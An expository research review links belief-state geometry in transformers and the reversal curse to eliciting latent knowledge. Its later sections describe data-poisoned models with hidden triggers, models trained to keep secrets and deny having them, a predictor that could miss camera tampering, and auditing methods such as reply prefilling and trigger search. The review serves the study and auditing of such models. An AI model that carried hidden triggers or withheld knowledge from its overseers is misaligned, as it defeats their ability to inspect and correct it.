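Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 strings. They recorded its residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and used linear regression to fit a single linear map from this vector to the three probabilities of the correct belief state. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal, even though the network had seen only letters in training.

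A map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to find a fractal in any data, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted to 20% of the network's inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the network's inputs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

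In Mess3, each belief state gives different probabilities for the next letter, so the network could have been storing only those probabilities. The researchers therefore used another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. They could recover these states only by combining the activations of all the layers. The distances between the recovered points closely matched those between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The match with the next-bit probabilities was much poorer, with an R² of 0.31.

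According to the theory, a predictor has reason to keep these distinctions because two pasts can give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for a later one. Merging such pasts would eventually make it less accurate. This doesn't mean that a linear map must be able to recover the belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the same task without a linear representation of them.

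Belief updating processes a string one token at a time, whereas attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. According to a summary by Simplex, a research organisation whose members did much of this work, the first attention layer adds up a separate contribution from each earlier token. This sum can only approximate the belief state, and the activations just after that layer have roughly the distorted shape expected from such a sum.

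These experiments can't distinguish forward causal states from reverse ones, because each process has the same statistics read backward as forward. In Mess3, a move between two hidden states is equally likely in either direction. In the other process, the same rule gives any bit of a three-bit block from the other two.

### Several hidden processes at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables at once, and tracking every combination of them quickly becomes impractical. Five processes with three hidden states each have 3⁵, or 243, combined states. A probability distribution over those states takes 242 dimensions, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Tracking each process separately takes two dimensions per process, or ten in total, and loses no information if the processes are independent given the tokens.

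Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five processes of this size. Each token stood for a combination of five outputs, but the network received only an arbitrary number from 0 to 431. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in its activations. Representing all the combinations would have required 135 dimensions. Larger networks, which had room for all the combinations, gave similar results.

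The researchers then made the processes slightly dependent, so that tracking them separately lost some information. The networks still learned to represent them separately first and added dimensions later in training. They seem biased toward a summary of the past with fewer dimensions, even when it makes their predictions worse.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, found separate representations in a network trained on the actions of two agents that respond to each other. To test whether the network used these representations, they replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's predictions and the ideal predictions for the new belief. Some of the other processes they tried were harder to steer.

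### Belief states in large language models

The networks in these studies were small and trained on the processes themselves. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead tested six ordinary language models with about two to nine billion parameters. They prompted the models with strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them designed for the study. The models' weights did not change, so anything they learned about a process came from the prompt.

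The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on activations from after the 15,000th letter recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99 at the best layer. The score was very low when the researchers shuffled the belief states or replaced them with random ones. They also edited the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Inserting an appropriate belief state left the predictions about as accurate as before, but inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

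These results come from processes the researchers selected because the models predicted them well. Even so, the best-studied model was typically only about as accurate as a simple predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Its activations contained more information about the process than its output reflected. Some of this information was not specific to one process, since a probe trained on one version often worked better on another than the theory predicts.

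The same test is much harder on natural text because nobody knows the true hidden states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for triangles and similar shapes in the activations of Gemma-2-9B. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, each active only occasionally, and then grouped features that pointed in related directions. Thirteen groups looked promising.

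A triangle can also appear when three unrelated features are active in different contexts, without the model representing a mixture of beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of two tests, and none of the three random groups did.

One of the five seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. It also had the highest score when Levinson edited the activations to steer the model's writing, but the random groups scored about as well as most of the other four. This is fairly weak evidence that Gemma has belief states about language, because there were only three random groups for comparison and the true hidden states aren't known.

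### What else the activations hold

A probe can show that a belief state is present in the activations, but not that the network has discarded the rest of the past, as a minimal predictor would. For example, once a minimal predictor had identified where the blocks of the random insertion process began, it would be in the same state after 001 as after 011.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers almost never produce the same activations for different texts. If a transformer starts with random weights and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1, every text that fits into its context window gives a different vector at the last token.

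The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' final vectors as a function of the weights. Because the transformer's operations are smooth, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve on a plane. It can't be zero for all weights, because some weights make the final vector depend on a token that differs between the texts. Randomly initialized weights therefore have zero probability of being in the set where the distance is zero. A gradient step can change the distribution of weights, but it can't collapse the distribution onto a set without volume.

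The proof has exceptions, because two tokens with identical input vectors would be indistinguishable and rounding could give two different texts the same final vector. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also made billions of comparisons in six language models. They found no two texts with the same final vector, and even the closest pairs were much farther apart than the threshold the researchers set for a match.

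The theorem doesn't show that a network can easily use all the information it keeps, since a difference in a distant decimal place would be enough to preserve that information. The theorem is compatible with the results on factored beliefs, because ten dimensions can account for most of the variation in the activations while small differences in the other dimensions preserve the rest of the text.

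The paper also gives a method for recovering a text from its activations at every position. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the recorded activations, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. The method inverts a forward computation by testing candidates, as a model does when it checks one Manchester band after another.

All of this concerns text the model has just read. A model's activations after the question "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" identify the question exactly, but they needn't contain the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the model can retrieve the answer, Uriah Hawthorne, from its weights.

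### Whether language takes more memory to model backward

One hypothesis is that language, like the random insertion process, is easier to predict than to retrodict, so its C− is larger than its C+. The main evidence is the loss gap between forward and backward models.

The strongest argument for the hypothesis is based on limited memory. Perfect models have the same loss in both directions, but a model with too little memory for the harder direction would have a higher loss there. In the three-symbol process, which illustrates this, the symbol after a 0 or a 2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the symbol after a 1 is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

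Suppose a model can store only one of two values about what it has read. This is enough for a predictor, which reaches the minimum loss of 1 bit per symbol. A retrodictor needs three values, so with only two it must treat two of the symbols as the same. If it merges 0 and 1, it is in the merged state three-quarters of the time, and the preceding symbol is then equally likely to be a 0, 1 or 2. Its loss is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits per symbol. No other choice of two values does better. With a third value, the retrodictor would also reach 1 bit per symbol.

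The measured loss gaps fit this account only partly. If the backward models lacked memory, larger models should eventually close the gap, but it kept growing with model size up to 8 billion parameters. Models of this size may still be too small to capture the long-range structure that is harder to model backward.

It is harder to explain why older architectures, GRUs and LSTMs, had smaller loss gaps than transformers. A shortage of memory should affect them more, because they compress all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access its activations for every token in its context window. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because GRUs and LSTMs also make less use of distant text.

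Estimates of C+ and C− for language would be a more direct test, but nobody seems to have published both. Hahn and Futrell (2019), in *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference*, came closest. They trained neural networks on 30-word sequences to compress the past while keeping as much information about the future as possible. For sequences of English parts of speech, the most detailed summaries stored about 20 nats to capture about 1.1 nats of information about the future. For actual words in five languages, the summaries stored about 60 nats, more than ten times the information they captured.

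Hahn and Futrell conclude that the statistical complexity of language is very high and perhaps infinite, although a small memory gives a reasonable approximation. Their estimates cover only the forward direction, so they can't test the hypothesis. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* (Futrell and Hahn, 2025) later found that real languages have lower excess entropy than artificially scrambled versions. That result can't test the hypothesis either, because excess entropy is the same in both directions.

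If the complexity is infinite, the hypothesis is difficult even to state. Crutchfield and colleagues split each complexity into the excess entropy and a remainder:

C+ = E + H(S+|S−) and C− = E + H(S−|S+).

They also note that the excess entropy of language appears to keep growing, roughly with the square root of the text's length. If it grows without limit, C+ and C− are both infinite and their difference is undefined. The hypothesis would then have to compare the two remainders, which could still be finite, or apply only to texts of a fixed length.

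### Why this would not explain the reversal curse

Even if modeling language backward takes more memory, there are three reasons to doubt that this causes the reversal curse. They are inferences from the cases already described, not published findings.

Invented facts take the same amount of memory in both directions. Suppose N names are paired one to one with N descriptions, all equally likely. To produce the description, a predictor must remember which name it has read, which takes log₂ N bits. To produce the name, a retrodictor must remember which description it has read, which takes the same number of bits. For the 30 facts in each one-order subset that Berglund and colleagues used, this is 4.9 bits. Specifying the pairing itself, one of 30! possibilities, takes about 108 bits whichever item comes first.

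The direction in which the models failed also changed with the training order. If one direction were inherently more demanding, it should have been harder whichever order the models had learned. Descriptions are longer than names, so the memory needed partway through an item may differ between directions, but that would not make the harder direction change with the training order.

The theory also doesn't assign a causal state to the reverse prompt. A past that can't occur has no definite probabilities for the future, and the reverse prompt never occurs in the training text. Shalizi and Crutchfield's proof that the epsilon-machine is unique makes an exception for such pasts because they have probability zero.

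The theory doesn't explain the reversal curse even if the relevant process is human writing as a whole, in which people state facts in both orders. The reverse prompt would then have a small positive probability, and a perfect predictor would continue it with the right name. A trained network that fails to do so departs from perfect prediction, and the theory doesn't account for that departure. The training objective offers a better explanation, since Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reverse recall requires the first item to have been a prediction target.

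The prime-number strings show that even a loss gap need not come from a difference in memory. At the point between the factors and the product, a perfect model must carry the same 17.64 nats in both directions. The trained backward model still did much worse, because factoring is harder than multiplying. Causal states don't measure how hard this computation is. Hongler, one of the researchers behind the experiment, also attributes the loss gap in language to computational complexity, according to DataSig's talk announcement, *Clément Hongler*.

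### Points and dimensions

C+ and C− may also measure the wrong kind of memory for a neural network, because they treat causal states as discrete, whereas a network represents them as points in a continuous space.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on processes that no ordinary hidden-state model of finite size can generate. The belief states of these processes still fit into a few dimensions when described with the mathematics of quantum states or a generalisation of it. The networks' activations matched these compact descriptions better than they matched the belief states of a conventional approximation. The networks ran on ordinary computers, but their activations can take this form because they are vectors of real numbers, which don't have to represent probabilities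 of separate states.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *36 - Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Riechers said that belief updating is more important than the epsilon-machine for understanding neural networks. This matters for the hypothesis about language because the asymmetry between the forward and backward directions disappears if one counts dimensions instead of states.

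The three-symbol process needs only one dimension for either prediction or retrodiction. A predictor uses two points on a line, one for each forward state. A retrodictor uses the same two points if the future starts with a 0 or a 2. If the future starts with a 1, both forward states are equally likely, so the retrodictor uses a third point halfway between the other two.

The same holds for any process that fits into a finite number of dimensions. The joint probabilities of such a process form a table with a row for every past and a column for every future. The number of dimensions a linear representation needs depends on how many rows are independent, meaning not weighted sums of other rows. Reading the process backward swaps the rows and columns, but every table has as many independent rows as independent columns, so the number of dimensions stays the same. A backward model may still have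 to distinguish more points, or points that lie closer together. In the process with two forward states and infinitely many reverse states, for example, all the reverse states lie on a single line.

### An experiment on an irreversible process

A direct test would train one network forward and another backward on an irreversible process, then look for both kinds of causal state in each. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *AI in a vat* (2025) defines a useful quantity for it, the retrodictive belief, which is the probability of each earlier hidden state given everything observed since. Hahn and Futrell had already found the forward states of the random insertion process in a neural network's compressed summaries of the past. The summaries formed three clusters that matched A, B and C. When they penalised memory more heavily, the clusters for A and B merged.

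The simplest irreversible processes would make a poor test. Thompson and colleagues study a biased version of the three-symbol process, which they call the heralding coin. Its causal states depend only on the last symbol read, in both directions, so a probe could find them even in an untrained network by identifying that symbol. The random insertion process is a better test because its states can depend on long runs of 1s.

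For this process, the theory predicts that once the forward network has read enough to identify the state, its activations will form three clusters at the corners of a triangle, one each for A, B and C. The backward network's activations should form four clusters, in the following places.

| Reverse state | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Place in the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
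| W | 0 | 0 | 1 | Corner C |
| X | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | On the edge from A to B, a third of the way along |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | Corner B |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | Corner A |

Looking for reverse states in the forward network takes more care, because the reverse state depends on future symbols and the network has read only past ones. A few symbols later, the network has usually read enough to determine the earlier reverse state, and a probe could test whether that state can be recovered from the activations. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the activations almost certainly determine it in some form, so finding it with a powerful enough probe would prove little. The test should be whether a linear probe recovers it better from the trained network than from an untrained one. The backward network would need the same test for forward states.

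To test whether memory causes a loss gap, researchers could repeat the training with networks of many sizes. Small recurrent networks would suit this better than transformers because recurrent networks can't access earlier tokens directly. If the hypothesis is right, the backward networks should do worse when memory is scarce and catch up as the networks grow. The golden mean process, which requires the same amount of memory in both directions, could serve as a control.

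## A model that cannot name its own trigger, and how one-way knowledge can be elicited

The reversal curse, whatever its cause, limits what people can find out about a model by questioning it. This matters most when the model has learned something that the people asking don't know and can't easily check.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the general problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

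Some action sequences might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so the footage still shows it. People would rate that footage highly too. But the predictor predicted the footage correctly, so it seems it must have taken the tampering into account. Eliciting latent knowledge means training the model to report facts like the tampering. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later restated the goal as separating the cases where the diamond stays in the vault from those where it only appears to.

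One approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. However, two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator reads the answer off the predictor's own model of the situation, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and nobody can provide correct training answers for those cases.

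Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define the problem as how to train a capable agent to report its beliefs accurately, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature and rainfall, but not about sunshine, which the station doesn't measure. The theorem states that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct.

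### Withheld answers and unreachable answers

The vault and the theorem both concern a model that has information but doesn't report it. The reversal curse is a different obstacle, because even an honest model may be unable to get from the question to the answer.

Both works make assumptions that exclude this obstacle. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, and that it computes the joint distribution of all the variables given the footage and the actions, which is enough to answer questions in any direction. They acknowledge that a real model would be messier, and suspect that this would make the problem harder. Friedl and colleagues assume that all agents make optimal use of their world models. A model that can identify what Uriah Hawthorne composed, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, violates this assumption.

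Training for honesty would not help with such a fact. If the model said it didn't know who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it could be accurately reporting what it can retrieve from the question. Developers who then trained it on the correct answer would be teaching it the reverse fact rather than eliciting it.

The vault could pose either kind of problem. An auditor might ask whether a particular sequence of actions tampers with the camera. That question is about the predictor's input, and models have little trouble reversing what they have just read. But the auditor might also ask which actions would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The predictor learned to go from actions to footage, and this question requires going from footage to actions. The system in the example can get around this by trying many action sequences and keeping the ones that give the footage it is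 looking for.

### Why a model cannot state its trigger

A trigger is a word, phrase or other pattern in the prompt that switches on behaviour a model does not otherwise show. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data, and the model may then pass ordinary safety tests because the testers never use the trigger. Testers could find the trigger more easily if the model could name it when asked.

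*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. The models could sometimes report that they had a trigger, but could not state it until training included reversed examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test worked. The researchers gave the model a response of the kind the trigger produces, asked it to write a prompt that would lead to that response, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger.

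Asking a model to name its own trigger tests reverse recall. In training, the trigger comes before the behaviour, but here the model is given the behaviour and must produce the trigger. The usual method of fine-tuning chat models makes this even harder, because the loss covers only the response. The trigger is in the prompt, so this fine-tuning never trains the model to predict it. By contrast, an invented celebrity's name at the start of a training sentence is a prediction target, although the model doesn't learn to predict it from the description that follows.

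A model can say that it has a trigger without producing it, which may be why that question is easier.

Reversed examples give the model the practice it lacked at predicting the trigger. Each one shows the model a response and asks which question most likely led to it. The answer is the original prompt, which includes the trigger. Shen and colleagues report that this worked in earlier research on large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

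Reversal training worked much less well in the researchers' own tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One model's trigger made it comply with harmful requests, and the other's made it write insecure code. The researchers scored each guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the true trigger by the number of different words in the two combined, so an exact match scores 1. They took the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt and averaged these scores over 100 prompts. Both models scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and only 0.02 and 0.042 after reversal training.

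Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the necessary reasoning ability and that the triggers they used were more complex than those in earlier work. The form of the question may also have mattered. Their reversed examples started from a response, but their test showed the model only a request and asked it to reflect on what its trigger might be, which it had not practised.

Using reversal training to find a trigger requires the training examples that contain it, and an auditor who has those examples could look for the trigger directly. The method might still help when the dataset is too large to read, since a program can reverse every example without anyone first identifying which ones contain the trigger.

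### Scoring candidates in the forward direction

There is another way to get a reverse answer, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Let a be a name and b a description. By Bayes' rule,

p(a|b) ∝ p(a) p(b|a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A model trained on names followed by descriptions should give good values for p(b|a). An auditor with a list of names can put each name before the description, record the probability that the model gives to the description, multiply by the probability of the name, and divide each result by the total.

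Suppose that there are 1,000 equally likely names. The model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the other 999. The probability of the right name is then

0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.0001) = 0.5 / 0.5999,

or about 83%. The same model might give the right name no more probability than a random one when asked directly, as the GPT-3 models did in the experiments by Berglund and colleagues.

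The result depends heavily on the length of the list.

| Names on the list | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 100,000 | 4.8% |

The right name still comes first in every row, because each of the others is 5,000 times less likely. In practice the probabilities for wrong names would vary, so a longer list would make it more likely that one of them ranks first.

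The method also fails if the right name is not on the list. Nwadike and colleagues treat the recall of an earlier passage in the same way, as a search for the text that maximizes the probability of the later passage given that text, multiplied by the probability of the text itself. They point out that searching every possible text is infeasible. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token sequences, and many names are longer. A shorter list of candidates would make the search feasible, but they ask where that list would come from if the later passage gives no clue.

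Each candidate requires one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the name and the description, so scoring 1,000 names takes little compute. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a program could go through the 1,000 celebrities on Berglund and colleagues' list and score her name as the mother of each.

Finally, the probabilities have to be reliable. Forward scoring uses the same description for every name, so its length and wording affect all the candidates alike. But fine-tuning on a small set of facts may teach a model to produce any of the descriptions after any of the names. If each wrong name gave the description a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the right name's share would fall from 83% to under 5%. The probabilities of the names matter too. If the right name were ten times rarer than the others, its share would fall from 83% to 33%.

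A trained model's probabilities need not be coherent, so they may not obey Bayes' rule. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) uses a diffusion language model to score an agent's possible actions by how well each one accounts for the task. Its theory assumes that the model's forward and reverse probabilities obey Bayes' rule, which the paper calls an idealization. The assumption fails badly in a next-token predictor with the reversal curse. An auditor could use the difference between the model's direct answer and the one calculated with Bayes' rule to measure how one-sided the model's knowledge of a fact is.

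Nobody seems to have published the simplest test, which is to train a model on facts in one order and then rank a full list of names by forward probability. Two studies come close, one with triggers and one with names.

### A search for triggers that work

Shen and colleagues followed their reversal training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. The model reasoned about its possible trigger and proposed one. The researchers added the proposed trigger to ten prompts and gave them to a fixed copy of the model. The model's reward depended on how often the copy misbehaved, so nobody had to know the true trigger.

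The share of misbehaving responses is an estimate of p(b|a), with the trigger as a and the behaviour as b. If R_works is this share and R_short is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward is

R = R_works × (1 + R_short) / 2.

The preference for short triggers acts like p(a) in Bayes' rule, because attackers usually keep triggers short to avoid notice. The training is effectively forward scoring, except that the model generates its own candidates.

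Five models, each with a different kind of trigger, went through this training. Their scores for naming the trigger rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1. In four of the five, the rewards jumped suddenly. Early proposals almost never worked, so the researchers kept the few promising ones and fed them back into training. In one example, an irrelevant phrase earned a reward of 0.09, the true trigger with an extra word earned 0.83, and the exact trigger earned 0.975.

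The results were also useful for defence. One model complied with 79.4% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Retraining it to respond safely to the proposed triggers cut this to 4.7%. Retraining with guesses the model made before reinforcement learning cut it only to 71.5%.

A search found phrases that triggered the behaviour, and training then taught the model to give them as answers. Shen and colleagues describe the outcome as self-awareness, but the model did not find its trigger by introspection. The search also finds triggers that nobody planted. The model trained to write insecure code proposed many natural phrases that had the same effect. For another model, whose trigger was a character repeated ten times, the search produced five repetitions, which were enough. All these results would be useful to an auditor who wants to prevent the behaviour, but they don't identify what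 was in the training data.

The model also had to propose the right trigger at least occasionally. The researchers started from models that had undergone reversal training, which had made the trigger a prediction target. Starting from these models may have been necessary, though reversal training raised the initial scores very little.

### A model that checks names by itself

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do something similar with the invented celebrities. They first fine-tuned it on the facts, including 60 that always put the name first. They also gave it 120 examples that asked for a random name from the dataset, so it would have some chance of producing each name. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about the reverse questions for 30 of the 60 celebrities, and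 tested it on the other 30.

In one successful case, the question described a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalled one name after another, wrote down what it remembered about each person and moved on if the description didn't fit. It went through more than a dozen people, including Uriah Hawthorne, and considered one of them twice. Each step used a fact in the direction the model had learned it.

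The fine-tuned model without this training failed even with 16 attempts at each question. The reasoning model did clearly better, and more attempts helped, but its accuracy on a single attempt remained low. It did much worse than a model with all the facts in its prompt. Chaudhry and colleagues give two reasons: a model can't check a name it never proposes, and it often makes mistakes when checking the names it does propose.

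Explicit forward scoring would avoid the first problem, because a program could go through all 120 names without skipping any. It might also reduce the second, because it would use the probability of the exact description instead of the model's written recollection of it. The reasoning model has the advantage of not needing an outside list of names.

Training the model to reason also doesn't require anyone to know the facts in advance. In another experiment, the researchers taught the model a second set of invented facts and did no further training on them. Adding inferences to the training data for the first set didn't help with the second, but the trained reasoning carried over. On strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, the reasoning model still did far worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. But an auditor looking for unknown facts can't prepare reversed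 examples of them, so a method that carries over to new facts is more useful.

### What probes can find

Some researchers look for knowledge in a model's activations instead of its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines how well a model knows a fact as the share of all pairs of correct and plausible wrong answers in which the correct answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external score does.

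The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and trained linear probes to tell from the models' activations whether an answer was correct. The probes detected on average 40% more knowledge than any of the external scores they tried. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

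Whether a probe can find a one-way fact depends on what is in the prompt. If the prompt contains only the question about *Abyssal Melodies* and the model has no link from the title to the name, a probe has nothing to detect. A probe trained on the right answer to this question could give it, but the knowledge would then be in the probe. Researchers have recovered belief states from activations, but these summarize text the model has just read, so they wouldn't contain the name either.

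The task was easier for the probes in *Inside-Out* because they were applied to a question followed by a possible answer. Once the model has read the name "Uriah Hawthorne", it can retrieve *Abyssal Melodies* in the forward direction, and its activations may reflect that the two match. Such a probe could detect a one-way fact only if someone supplied the name. When a model never produced the correct answer, Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand.

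Forward scoring uses only output probabilities, so it is an external score by the study's definition. The study tried three other external scores: the probability of the answer given the question, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. Some of the knowledge that appeared hidden might therefore be one-way facts that forward scoring would recover. The study can't settle this because it did not control the order in which the models had learned the facts.

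### Models trained to keep a secret

In the opposite case, the model can reach the answer but withholds it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word without saying it, another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but denied knowing the user's gender. In tests, the models used their secrets about as well as ordinary models that had the information in their prompts.

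A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret using various techniques. The most effective was to write the beginning of the secret-keeping model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let that model finish it. Another had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. These techniques let the auditor correctly guess the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

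Neither technique should help with a one-way fact. Starting the reply with "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is" gives the model the same kind of prompt that Berglund and colleagues used, and their models failed on it. The technique gets past a refusal, but it can't create a link the model never learned.

The researchers also looked for the secrets in the models' activations, for example by reading off which words the middle layers would predict. This helped the auditor, and the same information from models not trained to have the secret mostly did not, so the signal came from the secret. But it helped less when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the activations don't contain it. Even a fact that a model can retrieve may therefore be absent from its activations when an auditor looks.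 A fact that the model can't retrieve from the question should be even harder to find.

One result seems to count against a strict view of the reversal curse. The training data never stated the user's gender, yet the model could name it when the auditor wrote the start of the model's reply. The model had worked back from a pattern in its training examples to the reason for it. It may be able to name the gender but not a trigger because the gender affected every relevant answer and so was always active in the model, whereas a trigger has no effect until it appears. Gender is also a familiar idea with only two options in this test, while a trigger can be almost any string.

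### What a missing answer shows

If a model fails to name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, it may never have learned the fact, may have learned it only in the direction from name to title, or may be withholding the answer. Further tests should help separate these cases. The table gives the expected results, which nobody has checked side by side.

| Test | Never learned | Learned from name to title only | Withheld |
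|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the name | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Begin the reply for the model | Fails | Fails | Often succeeds |
| Forward scoring, with the name on the list | No better than chance | Ranks the name highly | May succeed |

The last entry is uncertain because training a model to keep a secret can change its probabilities. Almost every direct technique failed on the model with the secret word, because its training had strongly suppressed that word. Asking for the word in another language worked better. A low probability for the right answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the answer. In the celebrity experiments, however, nobody had trained GPT-3 to hide the names, so a missing link is the better explanation.

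A model also doesn't necessarily know everything that follows from what it has stored. Calderon and colleagues come close to assuming it does when they conclude from reverse multiple-choice questions that models are aware of a fact in both directions. By Bayes' rule, a model with accurate forward probabilities has enough information to answer every reverse question about the names on a list. But an outside program searches the list and calculates the answer, and the model may be unable to do either.

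This reasoning can be taken too far, as multiplication shows. There are about 46 million pairs of primes below 100,000. If a model could multiply any of these pairs correctly, a program could factor any of the products by having the model multiply pairs until one matched. But it would be odd to say that the model had known the factors all along, because the product itself determines them and a calculator could run the same search. The composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, by contrast, can't be worked out from the question and the list of names, so a successful search must have got the answer from the model. Running the same search on a copy that had never learned the fact would confirm this, much as Cywiński and colleagues compared their models with untrained ones.

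Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in the vault example could not have predicted the footage correctly without knowing about the tampering. This holds in their test case, where the predictor computes the probability of every variable. But a real predictor might have learned which actions lead to which footage without representing tampering as a separate fact, and a reporter would then have nothing to translate.

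A model's failure to name its trigger doesn't show an auditor that it is safe, because the model will still misbehave when the trigger appears. But the model also can't warn anyone about the trigger, or reveal it to an accomplice, unless it learns to search for it. The models that Chaudhry and colleagues trained could do such a search on invented names, so further training may let a model give an answer it can't give now, even if nobody teaches it the fact again.
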